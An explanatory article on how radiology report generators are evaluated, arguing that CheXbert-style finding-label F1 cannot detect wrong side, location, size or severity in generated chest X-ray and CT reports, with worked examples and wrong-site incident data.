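# Laterality, location, size and severity errors that finding-label metrics miss in AI-generated radiology reports

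## How generated chest X-ray reports are compared with a radiologist's report

A radiology report describes what a medical image shows. It is written by a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading such images. Report generators are AI systems that draft this text from the image. Much of the research on them concerns the chest X-ray, the most common imaging exam in the world. To judge a generator, researchers usually compare its draft with the radiologist's report for the same exam. One standard comparison checks only whether the two texts name the same findings from a fixed list of fourteen. A draft can pass that check and still put a collapsed lung on the wrong side, call a large collection of fluid small, or give the wrong position for a breathing tube. Researchers have proposed finer metrics meant to catch such errors, and some now train generators to score well on them.

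### What a report contains and what a generator writes

Chest X-ray reports are loosely organized into four sections, though many reports lack at least one. The Indication gives the reason for the exam. The Comparison lists the earlier images the radiologist looked at. The Findings section describes what is visible, whether normal or not, and the Impression summarizes the points that matter most for the doctor who ordered the exam.

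A finding is one observation in a report, such as a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Radiologists rarely just name a finding. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reprints a report in which the radiologist notes a new breathing tube with its tip 5.3 cm from the carina (the point where the windpipe divides), a small effusion on the left, and an unchanged consolidation at the base of the left lung. "New" and "unchanged" compare this image with an earlier one.

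The radiologist can make such statements because the hospital's system shows the earlier images beside the current one, along with a short text on the patient's condition and the reason for the exam. Generators often get less information. The generator in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues, 2025) takes only a single frontal image. ARIVE, the generator of Huang and colleagues, takes the current image, the Indication and, where they exist, the most recent earlier image and its report. Both write only the Findings section, which Muñiz-De-León and colleagues describe as the usual choice because it directly describes what is in the image. This is only partly true, since the radiologist's Findings will also mention that a consolidation is unchanged, which a generator with one image cannot know.

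### One dataset, one reference

Most of the studies use *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 377,110 images from 227,835 exams of 65,379 patients. All the patients came to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. Each exam has one or more images, usually a frontal and a side view, and one report, which a radiologist dictated during ordinary care.

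The official MIMIC-CXR test set is small. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues kept only frontal images with a Findings section, which left 2,210 test exams from 285 patients. In *RadEval*, a software package that gathers the field's metrics, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 2,347 test exams with a Findings section. Two papers that report results on "the MIMIC-CXR test set" may therefore have scored slightly different exams.

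For each test exam, the generator writes a candidate report, and a metric compares it with the radiologist's report, called the reference. Each exam has only one reference, which may be imperfect. Huang and colleagues had a radiologist grade 100 reference reports from 1 (unusable) to 5 (directly usable) without knowing who or what had written them. The references averaged 3.88, better than ARIVE's 3.47 but well short of 5. In the same test, a much larger general-purpose model, Qwen3.5, averaged 3.51, although it had reported 216 observations that the references lacked, compared with 66 for ARIVE. Huang and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who can see the image may accept some of those extra observations, whereas a metric that uses only the reference has to count all of them as errors.

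### From word overlap to clinical content

The first metrics came from machine translation and text summarization. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the generated report also occur in the radiologist's report, and penalizes generated reports that are too short. BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both reports in the same order, with gaps allowed.

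Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L are poor at distinguishing a correct report from an incorrect one. If the reference is "There is a small left pleural effusion" and the candidate is "There is no left pleural effusion," five words match in order, out of seven in the reference and six in the candidate. ROUGE-L is therefore about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the candidate denies the finding. "Cardiomegaly" scores zero against "the heart is enlarged," though the two mean the same. Xu and colleagues give both weaknesses, failure to recognize paraphrases and failure to assess clinical correctness, as the reason for the move to metrics that extract the medical content of the reports and compare that.

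Researchers still use word-overlap metrics such as BLEU-4. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) reports BLEU-4 scores and also uses BLEU-4 as the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase, because it moved in the same direction as the clinical metrics in the paper's tests.

### The fourteen observations

The most widely used clinical metric relies on a list of fourteen observations from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which is older than most report generators. The researchers made the list to train image classifiers on 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They chose the observations based on how often reports mention them and how much they matter clinically. There were too many X-rays to label by hand, so they wrote a program that extracted the labels from the existing reports. The percentages below are the shares of exams in their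 training set that the program marked as positive or as uncertain.

| Observation | Plain meaning | Positive (%) | Uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | none of the abnormalities | 8.86 | 0.0 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | widened outline of the heart and central chest | 4.81 | 5.41 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | 12.26 | 3.52 |
| Lung Lesion | nodule or mass | 3.65 | 0.57 |
| Lung Opacity | area of lung that looks too white | 49.39 | 2.31 |
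| Edema | fluid in the lung tissue | 26.06 | 6.17 |
| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid, pus or cells | 6.78 | 12.78 |
| Pneumonia | lung infection | 2.44 | 8.34 |
| Atelectasis | partly collapsed lung tissue | 15.63 | 15.66 |
| Pneumothorax | air between lung and chest wall | 9.23 | 1.42 |
| Pleural Effusion | fluid between lung and chest wall | 40.34 | 5.02 |
| Pleural Other | other changes in the lining of the lung | 1.3 | 0.94 |
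| Fracture | broken bone | 3.87 | 0.26 |
| Support Devices | tubes, lines, pacemakers and the like | 56.4 | 0.48 |

The program gives each observation a finding label with one of four values: positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report does not mention it. First it searches the Impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists had compiled. Then it classifies each mention using rules about the sentence's grammar, checking some uncertainty rules first, then negation rules, then more uncertainty rules. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a negation rule would match "exclude" and mark the pneumothorax as absent, so the program has to check for "cannot exclude" first. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Finally, the program combines the mentions of each observation. The label is positive if any mention is positive, otherwise uncertain if any is uncertain, and otherwise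 negative. The label "No Finding" is positive when no abnormality is labeled positive or uncertain.

Irvin and colleagues show the labels produced for a sample report. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" produces negative labels for both findings. A lung pattern that "can be seen with" infection produces a positive label for Lung Opacity and an uncertain one for Pneumonia. Old right rib fractures produce a positive label for Fracture, which omits that the fractures are old, on the right side and in the ribs.

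Rules like these miss anything their writers did not foresee, including misspellings. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a neural network. It uses a version of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, that had already been trained on biomedical text, and adds fourteen small output layers, one per observation. Thirteen of these assign one of the four values, while the one for No Finding assigns only positive or blank. Smit, Jain and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the CheXpert rules on a large set of Stanford reports. They then trained it on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, plus reworded copies made by translating those reports into German and back.

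On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports labeled by radiologists, CheXbert reached an average F1 (a measure of agreement, explained below) of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rule-based labeler and 0.805 for a single radiologist. Its F1 ranged from 0.940 for Atelectasis to 0.534 for Pleural Other. The labels used to compare two reports therefore already contain errors, with more errors for rarer and vaguer observations.

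### Precision, recall and label F1

With labels for both reports, the comparison becomes a matter of counting. Suppose a test set of 100 exams in which the references call Pleural Effusion positive 40 times and the candidates do so 50 times, with 30 exams in common. Those 30 are true positives (TP), the other 20 candidate positives are false positives (FP), and the 10 effusions that the candidates missed are false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of the candidates' positives that are right, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the references' positives that the candidates found, 30/40 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which works out to

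$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{60}{60 + 20 + 10} \approx 0.67.$$

Fracture, a rare observation, appears in 4 reference reports and 2 candidate reports, but only one exam has it in both. This gives TP = 1, FP = 1, FN = 3 and an F1 of 0.33.

There are two usual ways to combine these scores into one number. Macro F1 averages the scores of the observations, (0.67 + 0.33)/2 = 0.50. Micro F1 adds up the counts across observations, then applies the formula once: 62/(62 + 21 + 13) ≈ 0.65. The fractures barely affect the micro score because there are so few of them, but they count as much as the effusions in the macro score. A generator that does well on common findings and poorly on rare ones will have a higher micro F1 than macro F1.

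Label F1 applies this calculation to CheXbert's labels for all the observations on the list. The calculation needs two values and CheXbert assigns four, so positive becomes 1, negative and blank become 0, and uncertain can be counted as either. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) counts uncertain as positive in the micro scores, and as not positive in a second score that computes F1 for each report and then averages the results. In the Stanford data, counting uncertain as positive would nearly triple the number of positive Consolidation labels.

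Many papers also report label F1 for just five observations: Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly, Consolidation, Edema and Pleural Effusion. Irvin and colleagues chose these for clinical importance as well as frequency, so it is not quite right to call them the five common ones, as people tend to do. In their table, the two most frequent positive labels, Support Devices and Lung Opacity, are not among the five, and Consolidation ranks only ninth. Not every paper uses the same set. The "top five" in *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes Pneumothorax and Pneumonia but not Atelectasis or Cardiomegaly. Label F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the observations, the averaging and the treatment of uncertain labels all match.

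One strength of label F1 is that a generator can't score well on MIMIC-CXR by reporting every X-ray as normal. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) compared one fixed "normal" report with every reference in that dataset's test set, and the report got a micro F1 of 0.037 and a macro F1 of 0.008. On OpenI, another public collection of chest X-rays, the same report got a micro F1 of 0.420 but a macro F1 of only 0.040, which is about the average if one label (No Finding) scores 0.56 and the other thirteen score zero.

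### Still the routine measure

The CheXpert and CheXbert labelers are old for this field, and better ones exist. On 100 MIMIC-CXR reports labeled by three radiologists, Jiang and colleagues measured an average F1 for positive labels of 0.674 for the CheXpert rules, 0.695 for CheXbert and 0.805 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model given no examples to learn from. *Ran Score* (2026) replaces both the labeler and the label list, using a language model and 21 labels, but it still computes a macro F1.

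Most papers still use label F1. Huang and colleagues (November 2026) use macro label F1 over the fourteen observations as their primary measure (0.437 for ARIVE, 0.428 for Qwen3.5), and they also use a version of label F1 as a reward. Seibold and colleagues report label F1 for ten published generators next to their own, whose best scores were 0.626 (micro) and 0.409 (macro). *TransXplainRRG* (2026) reports both averages alongside BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L and uses the macro score to check whether its results hold up over repeated runs. *CCS* (2026) uses a weighted average. The software library f1chexbert computes the standard version, and *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses it for both the fourteen observations and the five.

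Xu and colleagues had radiologists count the clinically significant errors in 624 candidate reports, then computed the rank correlation between each metric and the error count. A good metric should correlate negatively, because a higher score should mean fewer errors. The correlations for BLEU (0.034) and ROUGE (−0.038) were indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for the CheXbert score was 0.074, which is small but statistically significant and in the wrong direction. Pooling all the reports may partly explain this, because an exam with many abnormalities has more labels to match and more to get wrong. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same exam and counted only omitted findings, the CheXbert score's correlation was −0.503, the second-best of all the metrics they tried.

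## What the fourteen finding labels record and what they discard

Label F1 can detect an omitted finding because the omission changes a label. Reporting a right-sided effusion as left-sided, or a small one as large, changes no label, so label F1 misses both errors. A larger test set or a different average would not help, because the labels don't record side or size.

### Many reports, one vector

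The argument has four steps:

1. A labeler such as CheXbert turns each report into a vector, here the list of its fourteen label values.
2. None of the fourteen values is a side, a size, a severity or a position. Two reports that differ only in such details therefore have the same vector.
3. Label F1 uses the vectors and nothing else from the reports.
4. So two candidates with the same vector always get the same label F1.

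In symbols, let $L(x)$ be the vector for report $x$. Any score that uses only the labels has the form

$$S(c, r) = g(L(c), L(r))$$

for a candidate $c$ and a reference $r$. If $L(c_1) = L(c_2)$, then $S(c_1, r) = S(c_2, r)$, whatever the function $g$ is. With four possible values for thirteen of the labels and two for No Finding, there are $4^{13} \times 2$ possible vectors, about 134 million, which sounds like plenty. But no number of vectors would be enough as long as none of the entries concerns the side.

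Researchers use many versions of $g$. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) defines micro and macro F1 over both five and fourteen observations. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) counts uncertain labels as negative. A stricter score could require all four values to match exactly. None of these versions can recover which side a finding is on, because the input to $g$ doesn't include it.

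Averaging over more exams doesn't recover the information that the labels discard. If a generator copied the radiologist's report for every exam in the test set but swapped "left" and "right" throughout, it would get a perfect label F1 unless the new wording caused labeling errors.

Labeling each sentence separately still loses the side of a finding if the labels are then merged. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* labels sentences separately, then merges the results much as the CheXpert rules do, so one positive sentence makes an observation positive. "No left effusion. Moderate right effusion." therefore gets one positive label, as does the same text with the sides swapped.

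### Three findings with every detail wrong

Suppose the reference report describes a moderate right pleural effusion, a small left pneumothorax, and an endotracheal tube (a breathing tube in the windpipe) with its tip 5 cm above the carina. The candidate report describes the same three findings but gives different details.

| Observation | Reference | Candidate | Label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
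| Pleural Effusion | moderate, right | small, left | positive |
| Pneumothorax | small, left | large, right | positive |
| Support Devices | tube tip 5 cm above the carina | tube tip in the right main bronchus | positive |
| The other eleven | not mentioned | not mentioned | blank |

With 1 for positive and 0 for blank, in the order of the CheXpert list (No Finding first, Support Devices last), the vectors are

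$$L(\text{reference}) = (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,1,0,0,1)$$

$$L(\text{candidate}) = (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,1,0,0,1).$$

That makes three true positives, no false positives and no false negatives, so label F1 is 6/6 = 1. Yet a doctor who trusted the candidate might put a chest drain into the wrong side and pull back a tube that was already correctly placed.

Many other candidates would also score 1. If the effusion and the pneumothorax can each be left, right or bilateral, and small, moderate or large, there are 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, all with this vector, and only one is correct. A candidate that consisted only of "Pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. Endotracheal tube." would also score 1, so label F1 neither rewards correct details nor penalizes wrong ones. The five-observation version leaves out Pneumothorax and Support Devices, so the candidate could omit the pneumothorax and the tube and still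 score 1.

If the reference is "moderate right pleural effusion" and the candidate is "moderate left pleural effusion", label F1 is again 1, while ROUGE-L falls to 0.75 because one of the four words differs.

Clinically, the candidate in this pair makes two errors. It misses the fluid on the right and reports fluid on the left that isn't there. If the list had separate entries for right and left effusions, there would be one false negative, one false positive and no true positives, and F1 would be 0. The problem here is therefore the labels used to compute F1, which don't record side, rather than the formula.

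Adding "left" and "right" as separate entries would not be enough. In the three-finding example, both reports have one finding on each side, so both would be positive for "left" and "right" and the score would still be 1. Each side has to be attached to its finding. *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality Through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings* (Mahmood, Yan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a pattern that has separate slots for the finding, its presence or absence, its anatomical location, its side and its severity. The two effusions then differ in the side slot, so their full patterns no longer match.

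Label F1 could still rank generators correctly if those that name the right findings usually put them on the right side too. Mahmood and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. They scored three generators on 439 chest X-rays, both on the findings alone and with location, side and severity included. RGRG came first both times, although its F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.331. XrayGPT was just ahead of a GPT-4 tool on findings alone (0.392 against 0.388) and just behind it with all the details (0.223 against 0.242). These gaps are too small to settle much, but they show how easily the order can change.

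### Labels that seem to contain a place or a size

Some labels imply a rough location or size, so step 2 of the argument is slightly too strong. A positive Cardiomegaly label refers to the heart and implies a minimum heart size. A positive Pleural Effusion label means the fluid is outside the lung. The labels record no detail finer than their definitions.

CheXbert labels a "mildly enlarged heart" positive for Cardiomegaly, and a severely enlarged heart belongs under the same label. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this change, from mildly to severely enlarged, as an example of a clinically significant error. Lung Lesion covers both nodules and masses, which radiologists usually separate at 3 cm. Another report described the right hilum (where the vessels and airways enter the lung) as "slightly more prominent." CheXbert labeled that report positive for Enlarged Cardiomediastinum,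 which omits both "right" and "slightly."

A severity word can also change a label by accident. Smit and colleagues trained an earlier network only to imitate the CheXpert rules, and it marked "mild cardiomegaly" as uncertain. If such a labeler marked "severe cardiomegaly" as positive, a score that counts uncertain as negative would fall when a candidate report replaced "mild" with "severe," and it would appear to detect the severity error. But it would fall just as far for a harmless rewording that changed the label in the same way.

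Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what happens with CheXbert. Its label F1 averaged 95.44 out of 100 when a rewrite made the severity seriously wrong, and 94.61 when a rewrite changed the severity wording harmlessly. The comparison is rough, since each average covers only ten pairs and the harmless pairs had less unchanged text around the edit, but a measure of severity should score the harmless changes clearly higher. For wrong locations, the average was 99.89, about as close to the theoretical 100 as a real labeler could be expected to get.

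Radiologists' wording sometimes mixes size with doubt. Smit and colleagues reprint a report that describes an effusion as "minimal if any." "Uncertain" would be a reasonable label for that, and it would distinguish the report from one with a large effusion. Descriptions of change over time can also leave a finding in doubt. Irvin and colleagues treat "heart size is stable" as uncertain for Cardiomegaly because a stable heart may be normal or enlarged. In both cases, the size or change affects the label only by leaving doubt about whether the finding is present.

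### A missing attribute, a missing category and a labeling error

Criticism of label F1 often runs together three faults that have different remedies.

| Fault | Reference and candidate | Label F1 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | "moderate right pleural effusion" and "moderate left pleural effusion" | 1, although the side is wrong | record the side with the finding |
| Missing category | "endotracheal tube" and "pacemaker" | 1, although the devices differ | a longer or finer list |
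| Labeling error | "mild cardiomegaly" and "heart is mildly enlarged," under the CheXpert rules | 0, although the reports agree | a better labeler |

A category can be missing because the list merges several findings into one label. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of radiologists' reasoning about chest X-rays, maps the findings they named onto the CheXpert labels. It groups endotracheal tubes, feeding tubes, central venous catheters, pacemakers, chest tubes, stents, spinal hardware and other items under Support Devices. A candidate report can therefore name a pacemaker instead of an endotracheal tube and still match. The wrong tip position in the three-finding example is a missing attribute, so a separate label for endotracheal tubes would still not record it.

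Other findings are missing from the CheXpert list entirely. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used 131 tags for chest X-ray reports. Of its 189,312 test reports, 10.5% had the tag for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 5.6% had the tag for a tortuous (winding) aorta, neither of which is on the CheXpert list. Smit and colleagues point out that when CheXbert leaves all fourteen labels blank, including No Finding, the report may contain an abnormality from outside the list, but the labels do not identify it.

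In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the fourteen classes a "narrow reference," meaning that categories are missing. *Ran Score* addresses this with 21 labels. But a longer list of findings still wouldn't distinguish a left effusion from a right one unless the new labels included the side.

Labeling errors are common enough to matter. The CheXpert rules label "mild cardiomegaly" positive but leave Cardiomegaly blank for "heart is mildly enlarged," because they search for "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how two experts each checked the released MIMIC-CXR labels for 120 cases. At least one expert disagreed with the label for 71 images, and for 61 of those the original report supported the expert. Jiang and colleagues found that the radiologist who labeled the MIMIC-CXR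 test reports by hand had also missed conditions mentioned in them.

Labeling errors rarely help the scores detect differences in attributes. If two reports use the same phrase that the rules miss, but one adds "mildly" and the other "severely," the labeler can make the same mistake on both, and the scores still agree. A perfect labeler would remove these mistakes, but the label vectors would still omit the attributes. Jiang and colleagues address the two problems separately in their metric. They use a language model to label the findings more accurately, then ask about the severity, location and other attributes of the findings that are present.

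### Similarity between CheXbert's embeddings

Some papers report a second score with CheXbert in its name, and the argument does not apply to it. *CURE* (2026) computes label F1, but it also runs each sentence through CheXbert's inner network and takes the resulting embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of corresponding sentences and averages the results. Two sentences with identical labels can have different embeddings, so this score can in principle fall when the side changes. (A cosine similarity between the two fourteen-value label vectors is another matter. Identical vectors always have a cosine of 1.)

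CheXbert's embedding has room to record which side a finding is on. The embedding has 768 numbers, and linear output layers compute 54 scores from them, one for each value that each label can take. The embedding can therefore vary in at least 768 − 54 = 714 independent directions without changing the labels. Apparently no one has directly tested whether any of those directions separates left from right. CheXbert's training did not reward keeping the side, since a left and a right effusion have the same correct labels. But the network started as a general language model, so some trace of the words "left" and "right" probably survives.

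Evidence from a different network suggests that a trace of side, size or severity in an embedding would not be enough for cosine similarity to catch errors. Prabhu and colleagues trained their network specifically to represent these and other attributes, and small linear layers could recover them from the finished embeddings. They then changed the side of a finding in one sentence of each full report and compared the altered report with a harmless paraphrase of the original. The altered report had the lower cosine similarity to the original in only 9.7% of comparisons for X-ray reports and 7.4% for CT reports. The paraphrase usually scores lower because it changes many words, while the altered report changes only one.

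A method that compared the reports sentence by sentence raised those figures to 45.2% and 63.0%. *CURE* also works sentence by sentence, which should help, but it averages over the sentences, so if one sentence in ten is wrong, the final score falls by only a tenth of that sentence's drop. CheXbert's embeddings, which were not trained on attributes, are unlikely to do better than those of Prabhu and colleagues.

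### Chest CT and the eighteen labels of CT-RATE

Chest CT has its own standard list of 18 abnormality labels, which comes from CT-RATE. This public collection contains 25,692 scans from 21,304 patients, each scan with a radiologist's report. RadBERT, another language model for radiology text, extracted the labels from the reports, according to *CT-AGRG* (2024). The labels include pleural effusion, lung nodule, lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) and a single entry for medical material. Each is either present or absent, so there are $2^{18}$ = 262,144 possible vectors.

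CT-RATE labels discard the same information. "Moderate right pleural effusion" and "moderate left pleural effusion" have the same label vector, as do "6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" and "25 mm nodule in the left lower lobe," although the larger nodule is much more worrying. This loss is arguably worse for CT than for X-rays, because CT shows the exact lobe and allows measurements in millimeters, and radiologists routinely report both.

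CT-RATE is still in regular use. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that writes CT reports, uses it to test both classification and report generation. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to reassign the 18 labels to the dataset's roughly 24,000 distinct reports and find mistakes in the original labels. This addresses labeling errors but cannot add a side or a size, because the new labels have the same 18 yes-or-no entries.

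A fixed label set can record location. *RadAgent* (2026) describes another CT dataset, RAD-ChestCT, which has 84 abnormality labels and 52 labels for anatomical location. But researchers who test on both RAD-ChestCT and CT-RATE need labels that the two datasets share. *Med3D-R1* (2026) maps 27 of the RAD-ChestCT abnormalities onto CT-RATE's 18 labels, none of which records location.

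## Errors of side and location

Laterality is the side of the patient's body on which a finding lies (left, right or both). Location is the finding's position apart from its side, such as a lobe of the lung, a particular rib or a level of the spine. If the reference report puts a pneumonia in the right lower lobe, a candidate report that puts it in the left lower lobe has the wrong side. A candidate that puts it in the right upper lobe has the correct side but the wrong location, and one that puts it in the left upper lobe has both wrong.

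Papers divide these errors differently, so their counts of "location errors" or "laterality errors" may cover different things. Li and colleagues treat side as part of location, and their example of a serious location error is reporting left rib fractures as right ones. Mahmood and colleagues keep the two apart, as does Field (2018) in *Adapting Verification Processes to Prevent Wrong Radiology Events*, whose "wrong side" category also includes imaging one side instead of both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, use "laterality confusion" more broadly. Their examples include a tear of the lateral (outer) meniscus of the knee reported as medial (inner), although both menisci are in the same knee.

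### The patient's left

"Left" in a report means the patient's left. Radiologists view a frontal chest X-ray as if the patient were facing them, so the patient's left lung appears on the viewer's right. CT and MRI slices across the body follow the same convention. A generator that named sides as they appear on screen would get every side wrong.

The side marker on the image can also be wrong or missing. Staff normally place a lead letter, L or R, in the X-ray beam to mark the side. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, from a children's imaging department, found 23 of 400 images incorrectly marked. More than half of the mobile X-rays, which staff take at the bedside of the sickest patients, had no lead marker. The heart's position usually shows which side is left, but some people's hearts point to the right.

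*Chest tube in the wrong place* (Molina, Ojeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with a gunshot wound to the left chest whose X-ray was mislabeled and flipped. Doctors followed the image and put a chest tube into his right side. An AI report generator given such an image could describe it accurately and still report the wrong side. If the image had also misled the radiologist who wrote the reference report, the generated report would agree with it.

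### Hard cases

Two rules settle most of the hard cases. A bilateral finding counts as two findings, one on each side, and a detail counts as wrong only if it contradicts the reference.

| Reference | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bilateral pleural effusions | right pleural effusion | left effusion omitted |
| right pleural effusion | bilateral pleural effusions | false left effusion |
| right effusion; left effusion | bilateral effusions | no error |
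| bilateral effusions, larger on the left | bilateral effusions, larger on the right | sizes on the wrong sides |
| trachea shifted to the right | trachea shifted to the left | wrong side |
| right lower lobe opacity | right lower zone opacity | no contradiction |
| right lung opacity | right lower lobe opacity | location unverifiable from the reference |
| pleural effusion | left pleural effusion | side unverifiable from the reference |

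A generated report that calls a bilateral effusion right-sided is still correct about the right side. Counting each side separately gives one true positive and one false negative, for an F1 of 0.67. Reporting a one-sided effusion on the wrong side gives an F1 of 0, though metrics differ in whether they count that as one error or two.

Language models can fail to recognize that two one-sided findings may equal one bilateral finding. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find side errors in real X-ray reports. On the reports from one hospital branch, GPT-4o made 59 mistakes. In 28 of them, it flagged an acceptable way of writing as an error, such as describing the two sides together or separately. A second method, which combined GPT-4o with hand-written rules, made nine mistakes, five of them because radiologists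 had mentioned the opposite side for comparison.

If both reports describe bilateral effusions but disagree about which is larger, a check that compares only the sides will miss the disagreement, even though it can matter. Stanford Health Care's *Incorrect Consent for a Chest Tube Insertion* describes a patient whose CT scan showed more fluid on the left. A resident obtained consent for a tube on the right and was making the first cut when another doctor pointed out the mistake.

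Midline structures such as the heart, trachea and spine usually have no side, but a shift has a direction, and reversing it is an error of side. Naming the wrong vertebra is an error of location. The same mistake happens in surgery. AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019) calls operating on the wrong level of the spine surprisingly common among neurosurgeons.

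Lobes and zones are harder to compare. A lobe is an anatomical part of the lung, and the right lung has three while the left has two. A zone is the upper, middle or lower part of the lung as seen on the image. The lobes overlap on a frontal X-ray, so a radiologist may give only the zone. An opacity in the right lower zone could be in the lower or middle lobe, so "right lower zone" is compatible with both "right lower lobe" and "right middle lobe", even though those two locations contradict each other.

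When a candidate report is more precise than its reference, or gives a side where the reference gives none, it may be right, but checking requires the image. Penalizing the extra detail discourages useful precision, while crediting it encourages guessing. The radiologist who labeled the reports for Weng and colleagues counted similarly ambiguous cases as correct because resolving them would have required the images. A candidate that omits a side given in the reference is less complete but doesn't contradict it.

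Even with these rules, side and location errors can be impossible to count separately. Li and colleagues give an example in which "right lower and left upper lobes" is rewritten as "left lower and right middle lobes." Pairing the findings by side gives two location errors. Pairing the two lower lobes instead gives one side error, plus a second finding with the wrong side and location.

### What a wrong side can cause

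In 2008, surgeons at Methodist Hospital in Minnesota removed a cancer patient's healthy kidney. According to MPR News' *Doctors removes cancer patient's one healthy kidney by mistake* (2008), the crucial error came several weeks earlier, when someone recorded the wrong kidney as possibly cancerous in the patient's chart.

A case described by ECRI, a patient-safety organization, shows the kind of harm that a wrong side in a radiology report could cause. Images from one hospital showed a suspected cancer in the right kidney, but the documentation placed it in the left. The hospital that operated had only the documentation. Its surgeons removed the left kidney, found no cancer, and then had to remove the right one. The patient became dependent on dialysis, and the cancer ruled out a transplant.

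Available images don't prevent wrong-side surgery if nobody looks at them. In Dublin, also in 2008, a surgeon removed a girl's healthy left kidney instead of the diseased right one. The Irish Times' *Wrong kidney removed despite concern of parents* reports that staff did not look at any X-ray images before or during the operation, even when they noticed that the kidney looked healthy.

The closest example for chest X-rays is thoracentesis, in which a doctor drains a pleural effusion through a needle. *Wrong-side thoracentesis* examined 14 cases from US veterans' hospitals between 2004 and 2011, all outside the operating room. Staff had not checked the images in seven cases, and the consent form didn't give the side in ten. Four patients developed a pneumothorax and three bled. Two died as a direct result of the procedure.

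Location errors also harm patients. Nashville Medical News' *Interventional Radiology Wrong-Site Procedure* describes a radiologist who froze tissue at the top of the correct kidney when the tumor was at the bottom. The tumor remained, and the patient needed a second procedure. The Doctors Company's *Interventional Radiology Wrong-Site Procedure* cites a count of 52 errors in such procedures, including 19 on the wrong side and 19 at the wrong site.

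Wrong-site surgery is rare. Kwaan, Studdert and Zinner (2006), in *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery*, found a rate of one in 112,994 operations among nearly three million. AHRQ PSNet notes that estimates like this cover only operating rooms, and that in one study of veterans' hospitals half of the errors happened elsewhere. Hospitals now require a final check of the patient, site and procedure, but checking against the paperwork won't help if the paperwork has the wrong side. Kwaan and colleagues judged that the final check might have prevented only 62% of the cases they reviewed.

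None of these accounts involves an AI-written report, and several of the mistakes arose in charts, surgical lists or consent forms rather than in a radiologist's report. The accounts are evidence that staff sometimes act on the side written in a document without checking the image, but they don't show how often a wrong side in a report leads to harm.

### How often radiologists get the side wrong

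Weng and colleagues had a radiologist check 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, all written for orders that named a side. The radiologist found side errors in 120 (1.20%). The rate was 0.57% among the 3,000 reports that covered a single order and 1.47% among the 7,000 that covered several, such as a chest X-ray together with a left shoulder X-ray. A second radiologist independently labeled 500 of the reports, including 100 of those with errors, and disagreed with the first on one.

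This check compared the text with the order and with itself, but not with the image. It would catch a right shinbone fracture reported on a left knee X-ray, but it would miss a left rib fracture reported as right on a chest X-ray, because a chest X-ray shows both sides. The 1.20% therefore excludes the kind of side error that matters most for chest X-ray reports.

The same study shows how hard it is to find rare side errors automatically. Among 1,804 reports from one branch, 18 had errors. GPT-4o and the method with hand-written rules each caught 16, but GPT-4o raised 57 false alarms and the rule-based method raised seven. On an artificial test set, in which half the reports had one "left" or "right" reversed, 97.9% of the reports that GPT-4o flagged contained an error. Weng and colleagues attribute most of the difference between GPT-4o's results on the real and artificial sets to how rare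 errors are in real reports.

*Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) examined 78,625 residents' reports from University Hospital Basel, where senior radiologists correct the reports before signing them. A program recorded every word the senior radiologists added or deleted. They added or deleted "right" 0.074 times per report and "left" 0.072 times, or about once every 14 reports for each word. Reports written with structured templates had fewer corrections overall, but no fewer corrections involving "right" or "left".

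Vosshenrich and colleagues describe the edits as confusions of left and right, which probably overstates the problem, because a senior radiologist who adds a missed finding in the right lung also adds the word "right." Replacing one side with the other changes both counts by one, so there were at most about seven such swaps per 100 reports, and probably far fewer. The rate depends heavily on the type of exam. In 24,694 reports on X-rays and fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging), the senior radiologists added "right" only 39 times.

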